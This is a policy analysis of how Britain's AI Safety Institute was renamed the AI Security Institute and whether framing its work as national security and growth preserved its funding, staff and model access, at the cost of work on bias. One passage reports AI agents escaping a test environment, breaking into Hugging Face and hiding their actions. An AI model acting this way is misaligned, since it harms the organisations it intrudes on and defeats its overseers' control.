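# Did presenting AI safety as national security and growth preserve Britain's AI Security Institute, and at what cost?

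## The institute and the question about its survival

The AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government. Its staff test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, study how to make them safer, and report their findings to ministers and the companies that build the models. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the first state organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI. Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it in February 2025 and began justifying its work mainly as a way to protect against security threats and support economic growth. The institute has since grown, and it still tests new models from leading companies. It is unclear whether the change of presentation helped bring this about, and what the country gave up for it.

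The institute works on what officials call frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee emphasise that these models, unlike conventional tools that perform a specific task, can serve many purposes, not all of them yet known. A model that drafts letters and corrects homework may also write malicious software, and its makers can find out how well only by testing it.

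### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 with £100 million of start-up money. A foundation model is an AI system trained on so much text, image or other data that people can use it for many purposes. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers compared the new team to the one that had handled Covid-19 vaccines. Besides working on safety, it was to build "sovereign" national capability and get foundation models into public services. Ministers also argued that people and businesses adopt technology they trust, so work on safety supports growth. That argument returned in 2025, but it predates the institute's present name by nearly two years.

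By September 2023 the emphasis had moved to risk, and the team had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), a system that writes software as well as people do could make cyberattacks easier, and a system that models biology well could do the same for biological weapons. Its advisory board included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, as well as Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser. National security officials were therefore advising the body some seventeen months before "security" entered its name.

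On 1 and 2 November 2023 the government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and on the second day it turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. The taskforce's other duties, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability, stayed with civil servants in the science department, so the institute began without those growth tasks. When ministers later tied the institute to growth again, they did so to justify its safety work and did not give those tasks back.

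Its first remit, the range of risks ministers asked it to cover, was broad. The UK government had limited the summit itself to two kinds of danger. One was misuse, as when a model helps someone to carry out a biological attack. The other was loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), went further and set four priorities for testing:

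- abilities that would help a malicious user, in cybercrime, chemistry, biology or large-scale disinformation;
- effects on society, including psychological harm, manipulation, loss of privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination;
- the strength of a model's safeguards, and how easily an attacker could break them;
- signs of possible loss of control, such as the ability to deceive operators or to copy itself without help.

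From the start, the AI Safety Institute's remit included social harms, meaning harms that need no hostile attacker, such as discrimination, manipulation, emotional dependence and job loss. In the launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised to explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute soon hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, as research director for its work on societal impacts. Any claim that the institute later narrowed should be judged against this early remit and appointment.

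### An adviser without powers

The taskforce was legally an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, though its leaders liked to call it a start-up inside government. The department's top official was accountable for the taskforce's spending, and ministers answered for it to Parliament. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported to the prime minister as well as to the science secretary, which was unusual for a team of that size. The institute inherited this position and kept it until July 2026, when a new government abolished the department and moved the institute to the centre of Whitehall.

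No act of Parliament created the institute, so ministers can rename, redirect or close it by their own decision. Nor does any act give it authority over anyone else. The UK government wrote in 2023 that the institute was "not a regulator", that it would not certify any system as safe, and that it would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The government also conceded that the research would depend on access to frontier systems, which companies had pledged but nobody could demand. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri write that the institute still cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. This is voluntary access, which depends on the developer's consent and not on any legal duty.

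Labour promised to change both facts. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), that a coming law would place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models and put the institute on a statutory footing with "a permanent remit". A year later an MP asked whether the institute would receive statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark (2025) replied, in *AI Security Institute*, that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point of use. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Elizabeth Rough (2026), found in October that the government had still not introduced the legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote a month later that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

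The institute lacks the statutory powers that a regulator would keep even if ministers lost interest, so it has had to keep persuading the people who fund it and the companies that supply it. A change of wording could matter because their support depends partly on how the institute describes its work.

### Safety and security

In 2023 the UK government defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack, theft or disruption. In the institute's current name, "security" instead means protecting the country from people who would use AI to harm it, which is close to national security. This report uses "security framing" to mean justifying AI safety work by pointing to such threats, such as cyberattack,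 biological weapons, crime and hostile states.

Much of the institute's work concerns both safety and security. Suppose an intruder of modest skill asks a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write code to exploit it. If the model complies and the hospital's systems fail, the harm to patients makes this a safety problem by the 2023 definition. It is also a security problem because there is an attacker, perhaps a gang or a foreign state. A safety researcher and an intelligence officer would both want to test how much of the attack the model can carry out. Such tests have become more pressing. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told MPs that frontier models were managing ever longer cyber tasks. By the institute's measurements, the length they could handle reliably had been doubling every five months since late 2024.

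Suppose an employer trains a model on records of its past hires, most of them men, and uses it to sort job applications. The model learns to rank women lower. Rough describes the general mechanism, in which training data that underrepresents certain groups leads a system to give biased outputs, and people then use those outputs to make poor decisions. Thousands of applicants may lose work this way without the employer noticing. This is plainly a safety matter by the 2023 definition, but it involves no attacker or hostile state, so a security service would have no reason to take it up.

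Loss of control falls between the hospital and hiring model examples, because a system that escapes its operators' control can do what an attacker does even if no human intends harm. In the summer of 2026, as Rough recounts, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, broke into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. An official could easily present that to colleagues as a security threat, but would struggle to present the biased hiring model as one. A move from safety to security therefore threatens the 2023 remit's coverage of social harms more than its other parts.

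### A growth-first government

The renaming came a month after the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Kyle had commissioned from Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the state research agency ARIA. Clifford proposed using AI to raise growth through more computing power, better access to public data, faster adoption in hospitals and schools, and "national champions" that would build frontier AI at home. His first principle was to "be on the side of innovators". He thought investing too little was much riskier than investing too much, and he wanted the state to protect citizens without blocking AI's potential. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, noted a shift in tone from safety and risk to opportunity and growth. A government with these priorities might well see a safety body as a burden. The body's findings could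 delay products that ministers wanted on the market, it employed scarce experts who could have been building things, and its name might suggest to investors that Britain thought of AI first as a danger. Tech Monitor reported that a House of Lords committee had already argued, while the Conservatives were still in office, that a narrow focus on safety put the country at risk of falling behind.

Clifford, however, listed the institute among Britain's strengths, recommended that the government "continue to support and grow" it, and asked that any regulation of frontier models preserve the trust it had built with companies. The UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) accepted the recommendation the same day and repeated the intention to make the institute a statutory body. This happened before the institute was renamed, which is evidence against the claim that the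 word "security" rescued it from ministers who were about to drop it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the government left funding to later Spending Reviews, in which the Treasury fixes departmental budgets, so its support in January did not commit it to any funding in June.

### What there was to preserve

Safety capacity is a better measure than survival, because an institute can keep its name and offices but lose the ability to do its job. Safety capacity is what the state needs to assess frontier AI: money, expert staff, access to models and standing inside government.

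The institute's funding was always less secure than its launch suggested. In 2023 the UK government pledged to continue the taskforce's funding each year until the end of the decade, but only if the institute showed that it still needed that much.

Staffing had the lowest starting point. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science department employed one frontier AI researcher. The Frontier AI Taskforce used its researchers' combined years of experience as a rough metric of "state capacity". The institute had 23 technical researchers by early 2024 and more than 30 by its first anniversary. It now has over 100 technical staff.

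The most important kind of access is pre-release access, in which a company lets the institute test a model before the public can use it, while the developer can still fix any faults the testers find. Standing is harder to measure, but it shows in whether the institute's findings reach decision-makers and whether those decision-makers would defend the institute in a dispute with the Treasury or a foreign government.

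Each part depends on the others. Money pays for staff, skilled staff give companies a reason to share a model, and access produces the findings that get ministers' attention. But the institute can lose one part without losing the others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in autumn 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and 17 days passed before access returned. A larger budget would not have prevented that. Each part also depends on a different audience. The Treasury controls the money, companies control the models, and recruits decide whether the work is worth a lower salary. A framing that appeals to one audience may not appeal to another.

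### Three versions of the claim

In February 2025, ministers recast the institute as a defence against security threats and a support for growth. The new framing helped preserve the institute if it has more safety capacity in late 2026 than it would have had under the old name and reasons. Nobody can observe that alternative, so a rise in budget or staff since 2024 proves little by itself. Models became far better at hacking over those years, which would have raised demand for testers under any name. A cut would not show that the framing failed either, since the cut might have been deeper without it.

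The counterfactual also differs less from what happened than the institute's two names suggest. In 2023 the institute already had intelligence officials among its advisers, and its founding document included a promise about trust and adoption. In 2025, the weight given to each reason changed, as did the prominence of social harms. The effect of this change in emphasis is harder to detect than that of a change in kind, and probably smaller.

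People who say that the framing "saved" the institute may mean different things. Some may mean that ministers or officials feared for the institute and chose the language of security and growth to protect it. Evidence of that intention would have to come from the people involved, in papers, memoirs or testimony. The institute's survival is not enough evidence, because ministers may simply have believed that cyberattacks and biological weapons were the gravest risks. Even proof of the intention would not show that the plan worked.

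Another version of the claim is that the framing helped the institute, whether or not anyone planned it, by giving the Treasury a reason to fund it, making cooperation easier for American companies or drawing it closer to the security agencies. The evidence for this would be particular decisions, such as a funding award, an access agreement or a move within Whitehall, that favoured the institute because of how ministers described its work.

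A sceptic would say the framing made no difference to the institute's survival, because the institute had a good record, Clifford had endorsed it under its old name, and models were becoming more dangerous so quickly that any government would have kept a team able to test them. Even so, officials could still have chosen the framing deliberately, as a precaution against a threat that never came.

Whether the concessions were worthwhile also depends on which version is right. If the new language secured money and access that the institute would otherwise have lost, it may have been worth accepting a narrower remit and a weaker case for binding rules, meaning legal duties on developers that a public authority can enforce. If the institute would have kept its capacity anyway, it gained nothing from whatever it gave up on bias and other social harms.

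## What theories of security framing and agency survival predict

New reasons for a public body's work can protect the body only if they change how somebody treats it. Political scientists have studied such effects in other fields, and their theories suggest what to look for in the institute's case.

### Turning a problem into a threat

Securitisation is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the process starts when an actor with authority, usually a minister or a government, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the state, the economy or a species. This declaration alone is only a "securitising move". If an audience accepts the claim,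 the actor can take emergency measures that the normal rules would not have allowed.

Under this theory, the attention a danger gets need not match the number of people it hurts. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet governments have treated terrorism as a primary threat since 2001 and used it to justify surveillance and war. In the same way, officials could shift their attention from the biased hiring model to a biological attack that may never happen.

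In the institute's case the speaker was Peter Kyle, the science secretary, who announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. Kyle told Parliament that he wanted to safeguard national security and protect citizens from crime, and that the prosperity he expected from AI would be impossible unless the country reduced the risks. He was therefore defending the economy as well as the state, which joined the security framing to the growth framing. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) listed the dangers as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He called them "serious AI risks with security implications", which is much milder than calling them a threat to the nation's survival.

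The audience is harder to identify. Kyle addressed a security conference and Parliament, but the people who could do most for the institute were in the Treasury, the intelligence agencies and the AI companies, and perhaps in Washington. None of them had to say publicly whether the new description persuaded them, so their later actions are the main evidence of whether they accepted it.

After the renaming, ministers took no emergency measures, suspended no rules and gave the institute no new powers. Anything it gained was more ordinary, such as money, attention or a place nearer the centre of government. By the strict 1998 definition, the renaming was at most a securitising move. But Buzan and his colleagues also recognised a more modest use of security language. Floyd, in *Security and the Environment*, quotes their remark that securitisation has "tactical attractions", such as getting enough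 attention for environmental problems. People who say the new framing saved the institute mean something close to this.

Floyd also revises the theory in a way that suits the British case better. On her account, securitisation has happened once the relevant people change their behaviour and cite the threat as their reason, even if they break no rules. She then asks who benefited, inferring that the speaker meant to protect whatever was under threat if the action matches the rhetoric, but may have wanted something else, such as a reason to exist or continued funding, if it does not. Floyd calls the latter case "agent benefiting securitisation". Her example is the Clinton administration, which described environmental damage as a threat to the American people but took little action to match, so she concludes that the administration itself was the beneficiary.

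Applying this test to Kyle's motives, by comparing the threats he named with the institute's work, would tell us little. The institute had tested models for cyber and biological dangers since 2023, so its work would match his rhetoric whatever he intended. A public body can also protect the public and its own budget at the same time. The later history of Floyd's case is more useful. Under George W. Bush, environmental security lost its security label and then almost vanished from the political agenda, so the label had given it no lasting protection. How the government that took over in July 2026 treated the institute is therefore a stricter test of the framing than any decision by Kyle's own colleagues.

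### A reputation with several audiences

Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, uses the case of Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture, to explain why some agencies get their way and others do not. In 1905 Pinchot persuaded Congress to transfer the national forest reserves from the Department of the Interior to his own department, two years after the Speaker of the House had called his bureau a fraud. Pinchot had publicised the bureau's work until much of the press believed that nobody else knew as much about forests. He had also assembled supporters with little else in common, among them women's clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade.

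Carpenter defines bureaucratic autonomy as officials acting as they wish and politicians deferring to them, even though the politicians would prefer something else. Agencies earn it through reputation. They must offer something politicians cannot easily get elsewhere, and have the ability to deliver what they publicize. They also need varied supporters, because an agency that relies on one party or industry is vulnerable if that patron loses interest. Formal authority and money are not enough. The Interior Department controlled vast public lands and received more than $100 million to develop dry land, but its Reclamation Service squandered the money and Congress put its projects under outside review.

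On this account, the institute's new language would help if it won over more supporters than it put off. Talk of security should appeal to the intelligence agencies, and talk of growth to the Treasury and companies. Other audiences might withdraw their support. AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, responded to the renaming by warning about the use of frontier models in defence and national security. It too argued partly in terms of security, saying that the models' cyber vulnerabilities could endanger the country.

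Carpenter's work also supports the sceptic, since politicians may have kept the institute because its testers were good and hard to replace, whatever its name. Its survival does not show that it was autonomous, because a minister chose its new name and justification. It would be better evidence of autonomy if staff kept studying social harms after ministers lost interest, and ministers let them.

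### Moving an issue to other decision makers

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain why most policies change a little each year and a few change suddenly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* traces both patterns to the same political institutions and to the limits of human decision-making. Nobody can attend to every issue at once, so specialists handle most issues quietly as long as people agree on what each one is about. When someone redefines an issue, others claim an interest in it, and the decision may move to a different "venue", or institution with the authority to make it.

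Baumgartner and Jones give the example of tobacco, where Mississippi's attorney general promoted new legal theories about the industry's liability and others copied them. The eventual settlement cost the companies hundreds of billions of dollars and ended tobacco advertising on billboards.

AI safety belongs to a science department if it is a scientific problem, but national security officials have a claim to it if it is a security problem, and so does the Treasury if it is a condition of growth. The theory therefore predicts that reframing AI safety will bring in new people to make decisions about the institute, and that its fortunes will then change abruptly. These people would bring their own priorities and would be unlikely to rank biased hiring software high among them.

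The theory fits Britain imperfectly, because Britain has no state governments or state attorneys general for frustrated campaigners to turn to. Ministers can also move a body around Whitehall for their own reasons. The institute's transfer to the centre of government in July 2026 came seventeen months after the renaming, when the science department was being abolished, so it may not be a change of venue in the theory's sense, though it resembles one.

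### Studies of AI policy

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI, mostly by analysing policy documents. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) coded 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press. It distinguished a language of threat, which names an adversary and justifies secrecy or exceptional measures, from a language of risk, which describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precaution. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentioned China 696 times, and about 11 per cent of its coded passages concerned militarisation, against 3 per cent for regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, under 2 per cent concerned militarisation and 20 per cent regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an organisation's mandate shapes which language it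 uses. If so, moving the institute closer to security bodies might change how its staff describe their work. However, the study analysed texts and did not track what happened to any agency afterwards.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear close together in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, but not Britain. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. They conclude that governments use the same vocabulary while governing different things, and that securitisation theory explains how AI reached the political agenda better than it explains what officials do afterwards.

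*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), the closest study of the institute itself, rates six arrangements for governing AI against criteria from political theory. Rost judged the institute's accountability adequate, because it publishes evaluations and answers to parliamentary committees, but he judged its legitimacy and resilience strained. The institute's lowest mark was "failing", for the power to correct or halt an AI system, which it lacks. Rost acknowledges that these are one person's ratings, and he did not test whether the institute's new name had protected anything.

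Rost counts it as a weakness that nothing would replace the institute if it lost political support. By Carpenter's reasoning, this is also a strength, because politicians hesitate to close the only body that can do a job they want done. Who is right here depends on how much ministers want the testing.

### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories lead to expectations about the institute that budgets, publications and official decisions can support or undermine.

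| Evidence | If the framing protected or reshaped the institute | If it made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Funding holds or rises after February 2025, and officials cite security or growth as the reason | Funding follows plans that predate the new name |
| Standing | Security officials or the Treasury take a larger part in decisions and defend the institute | The same people decide as before |
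| Comparable bodies | Bodies without a security purpose lose money or influence | They do just as well, or bodies with one lose too |
| Topics | Work on bias and other social harms shrinks | The mix of work stays close to the 2023 remit |
| Openness | Staff publish less and do more classified work | Staff publish as much as before |

Only the institute's funding, its standing and how it compares with other bodies are evidence of whether the framing protected it. A fall in research on bias would show that the new priorities affected its work, but not that they brought in any money.

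Comparing AISI with other institutes is the closest we can get to seeing what would have happened under a different framing. But the American safety institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, differ from AISI in much more than the language their governments use about them. Similar changes across institutions may also have different causes. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing AI by its behaviour, describes a shift away from "safety" in the names of the British and American institutes and the international AI summits, and attributes each change to a different cause.

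*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies securitisation theory to advanced AI, gives a reason to expect more secrecy when AI is treated as a security issue. According to the paper, security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part in a programme, while published research and open-source software make such control harder. Secrecy is hard to measure because classified work leaves few public traces. But the institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and if it stopped, that would be a visible sign of change. A drop in published test results would be more ambiguous, since companies also ask for confidentiality to protect their products.

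Even if every prediction in the middle column were correct, the theories would offer only a possible mechanism. Buzan and his colleagues deliberately left aside whether a threat is real, so their theory cannot distinguish the effect of a minister's persuasion from the effect of a model's actual danger. Only the record of a particular decision could separate the two, such as a Treasury paper in which officials gave security as the reason for an award.

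### Why the theories disagree about binding rules

A government that believes it faces a grave threat may take strong powers against it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that securitisation would probably have to happen before the state could register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability. More modest duties, such as reporting test results, would not require it, because ordinary politics already produces similar rules for medicines and aircraft. On this view, the security framing should have strengthened the case for compulsory testing in Britain, or at least not weakened it.

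*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues, to the contrary, that policymakers who equate national security with leadership in AI create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". It finds American companies using that argument in their submissions to the federal government. The disagreement is partly about what "security" means. Fear of criminals with powerful models gives a minister a reason to restrain the companies that build them, while fear of falling behind a rival country is a reason to leave those companies alone. Kyle spoke mainly about the danger from criminals, but the growth framing introduces something like the second fear, because it presents AI companies as a source of prosperity that heavy rules might drive away.

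Framing AI safety as security can also favour quiet cooperation between officials and companies. Officials who already receive unreleased models may prefer to protect that relationship, and companies may find it easier to share sensitive results with a discreet partner than with a regulator.

Guo and Zhang give a reason to doubt that theory can settle the question. Europe and the United States both described AI as a source of serious risk, yet Europe passed a binding AI Act while American policy left much more to industry. Britain's failure to legislate is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about the effects of the security framing. The reasons ministers gave for the delay are better evidence, especially if they cited the companies' goodwill or the need to compete.

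## What ministers and the institute said

Since November 2023, ministers have explained the institute's purpose in a launch paper, a speech, a letter, statements to Parliament and press releases. They used growth as an argument in all of these from the beginning. The bigger change in February 2025 was that ministers removed bias from the list of risks and added fraud and child sexual abuse.

### The case for the institute before 2025

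In its launch paper of November 2023, the UK government argued that the country would "only unlock the benefits of AI" if it could manage the risks. It said the institute would encourage people to adopt advanced AI by making it safer, and would give Britain a bigger stake in an important technology by serving as a research hub. Besides setting the four priorities for testing, ministers mentioned chatbots that had given biased advice or encouraged harmful acts, and suggested the institute might develop ways to search training data for bias. They also argued on national security grounds for having a state body, because some tests require very sensitive knowledge that only governments can use.

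Labour kept the argument about growth when it took office in July 2024. That month it presented its planned law on the most powerful AI models as a way to end uncertainty for developers, strengthen public trust and give businesses confidence.

In the UK government's Action Plan of January 2025, Matt Clifford recommended keeping the institute for other reasons, without mentioning national security. He wrote that it had been the first safety institute to test frontier models before their release, and that its success was giving Britain influence abroad. More money, he argued, would help it stay ahead and keep attracting leading researchers. He wanted it to give out more grants and to expand its model testing, its basic safety research and its work on "societal resilience", or helping society cope as AI spreads through important services.

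The UK government agreed to the recommendation, so in January ministers in a growth-minded government could already defend the institute on grounds of prestige, talent and trust, as well as security. But influence abroad is worth less if other governments stop caring about safety, and within a month the most powerful of them had announced that it was doing so.

### From Paris to Munich

The announcement came on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. US vice president JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", according to the Spectator's transcript, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He also promised that American AI systems would be free from "ideological bias" and that his government would never restrict free speech, according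 to AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). The Los Angeles Times's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described Vance as using the summit, and a security conference in Munich later that week, to display President Trump's forceful diplomacy.

Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which 60 national governments, including China's, had endorsed. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but had refused to sign because it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. Downing Street also said the declaration did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique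 over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Three days later, Kyle linked the institute to the same two ideas.

Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. BusinessCloud quoted a spokesperson as saying, "This isn't about the US." The Law Gazette thought the two governments had refused for opposite reasons, since Britain seemed to find the declaration too vague while Vance objected to regulation in general. When a peer asked about the decision in July, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated the February explanation almost word for word. Officials often reuse an agreed line, so her letter adds little to the original statement.

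On 13 February Axios (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that Britain was about to drop "safety" from the institute's name, and mentioned the policy change in Washington alongside the news. Kyle announced the new name in Munich the next day. The accompanying press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with the American AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services.

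### The risks that stayed and the risks that went

In the press release, ministers named the same dangers, from biological weapons to fraud, that Kyle later listed for Chi Onwurah. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work with a Ministry of Defence laboratory on the risks of frontier models. Kyle gave examples in his speech, which the government published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. In one, attackers used faked live images to impersonate bank officials on a video call and stole $25 million. A general audience would recognise such a crime more readily than most of what the institute had been testing for.

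The table compares what ministers cited when arguing for the institute, or for AI security more broadly. The January 2025 entry covers Clifford's recommendation and the passage that introduces it.

| Text | Attacks and crime | Loss of control | Bias and other social harms | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch paper, November 2023 | Cybercrime, chemistry and biology, disinformation | A priority for testing | A priority for testing | Safer AI leads to wider adoption |
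| Action Plan, January 2025 | None named | Not named | "Societal resilience"; the interests of marginalised groups | Safety work can drive growth |
| Press release, 14 February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Not named | Bias excluded | In the title |
| Munich speech, 14 February 2025 | The same, with examples | "Catastrophic" | Bias treated as a matter for politicians | Impossible without reducing the risks |
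| Letter and written statement, 24 February 2025 | The same | Risks "from the models themselves" | Bias left to other programmes | Impossible without reducing the risks |
| Treasury announcement, October 2026 (security section) | Cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats | Not named | Not named | Depends on resilience to threats |

Loss of control remained a concern of the institute after the renaming, although the press release left it out. The omission led some readers to conclude that the institute had given the subject up. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote in Fortune that it no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for AI "running amok". But Kyle told the Munich audience that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI might undermine human control. Ian Hogarth,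 the institute's chair, said much the same in a remark published in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Ten months later, the AI minister said in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), that the possibility warranted "close attention" and that the institute's role was to gather evidence on it. One might expect the subject to survive the renaming, because officials can describe loss of control as a danger to the country.

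Bias did leave the institute's remit, but ministers described the change in two ways. In the press release, the UK government promised that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle repeated this in his letter to Chi Onwurah. He used softer wording in Munich, where he said that the institute's staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" because they were scientists, not politicians. His written statement to Parliament was similar. The letter and the written statement are both dated 24 February, so the softer wording was not a retreat under criticism.

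In the softer version, Kyle ruled out a job that nobody had given the institute. In the 2023 launch paper, the government asked it to test models for biased outputs, not to decide what counts as discrimination. A scientist can measure how much lower the hiring model ranks women without deciding whether the employer has broken the law. By treating bias as a question for politicians, Kyle made it seem that the institute was losing nothing, although ministers were withdrawing a scientific task that their predecessors had given it.

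Freedom of speech had not been one of the 2023 priorities either, though disinformation and effects on democracy had. It appeared beside bias in the British texts three days after Vance had paired the two in Paris, which suggests, but does not show, that someone drafting them was thinking of American listeners. However, Vance was complaining of ideological slant in AI systems, while Kyle also spoke of discrimination, and a British minister would have known without Vance that free speech was a sensitive subject.

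Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias and had received no reply by the time of publication, while critics such as the Ada Lovelace Institute asked whether there was still a plan. Kyle did answer this in his letter, writing that the science department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination by AI, and through AI assurance, which means checking that systems are safe and responsible to use. Ministers had divided up risks like this before, when the UK government narrowed the scope of the Bletchley summit and pointed to the OECD and other international bodies for work on the remaining risks. In 2025 neither of Kyle's programmes, as he described them, involved testing unreleased frontier models, so it was unclear who would look for bias before release, when a developer could most easily correct it.

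The government also narrowed the promised audience for the institute's findings. In 2023 it had said that the institute would "make its work available to the world", except where sharing would be unsafe. In Munich Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, but said that ministers could not discuss those results publicly and would share them with allies. Transformer reported that Politico had found related changes on the institute's website. Staff had removed "public accountability" as a reason for evaluating models and now wrote of keeping the public "safe and secure". They had also removed references to "unequal outcomes" and changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience". Clifford's plan had already used "societal resilience" in January, so at least one of the new terms predated Vance's speech.

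### Whether the institute's work stayed the same

Kyle also said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security". Both statements imply continuity, which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to focus on bias, because that promise suggests the institute was giving something up.

Hogarth had good grounds for his claim. The taskforce had security officials on its advisory board because, he wrote in its first progress report, several frontier risks touched on national security. In September 2023 ministers told Parliament in a written statement that they had renamed the taskforce to acknowledge its work on systems that could threaten "public safety and global security". By the end of October, according to the second progress report, the taskforce had 11 partner organisations, working on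 biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI rather than bias.

Other evidence suggests that the institute was interested in AI's effects on society. Meyer pointed out that it had explicitly addressed the manipulation of public opinion and the risk that AI in transport or the emergency services would reinforce social biases, and had invited researchers to apply for grants to study them. It had also hired Chris Summerfield to direct research on societal impacts.

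All three claims can be true if "focus" means the main subject rather than the only one. The institute may have concentrated on security since 2023, treated social harms as a secondary subject, and continued the same projects after February 2025. In that case the promise about bias changed nothing, and ministers had little reason to offer it as proof that the institute's focus would be "clearer than ever". If staff gave up work on bias that they would otherwise have done, Kyle's claim was false. Only the institute's projects and publications can show which happened.

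Taken literally, Kyle's claim was false on the day he made it, because he was launching the criminal misuse team and giving the institute a leading role in testing models from all countries. He probably meant that existing projects would continue. His written statement to Parliament is harder to defend. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's "essential remit" and the priorities its staff had "always focussed on", but the institute's first published priorities included systemic discrimination. "Always" is therefore wrong about the remit, though it may fairly describe how most of the staff spent their time.

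In January the government said it intended to make the institute a statutory body. In February ministers left this out of the press release, speech, letter and written statement without comment. Kyle had not publicly abandoned the idea of a law, however. In an interview with The Times the weekend before Munich, which Transformer summarised, he said he was confident that Trump would not oppose compulsory testing of the leading companies' models.

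### The Treasury takes up the argument

Later ministers still used "safety" alongside the new language, but the institute's change of name had changed what officials were likely to mean by the word. In a parliamentary answer of March 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that the institute worked with the national security community to ensure that AI delivered on its "potential for UK growth", and also praised "the scientific field of AI safety". The AI Security Institute's examples of its research still include societal resilience and AI's influence on people's views, but not bias or discrimination.

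The Treasury gave the clearest statement of the combined security and growth framing. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced more money for the institute as part of an AI package. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put the institute under the heading "AI Security". Officials wrote there that the economic opportunities from AI would "only be realised if" infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. They said this protection would give investors confidence and encourage firms to adopt AI.

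This repeats the reasoning of the 2023 launch paper but drops biased advice and psychological harm from the list of risks. The growth argument could still cover them. If people adopt only technology they trust, biased hiring software is also bad for growth, because applicants who expect it to treat them unfairly will object to its use. Ministers' reason for dropping bias from the institute's remit came from the security framing rather than from growth alone, since under that framing a risk counts when it threatens the country or helps a criminal.

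Job losses are a partial exception to this narrowing, because ministers still addressed them, though not as part of the case for the institute. The same announcement included yearly funding to study how AI will reshape work, and Healey said he shared working people's concerns. But the Treasury listed this study separately from the institute's funding and outside the section on security.

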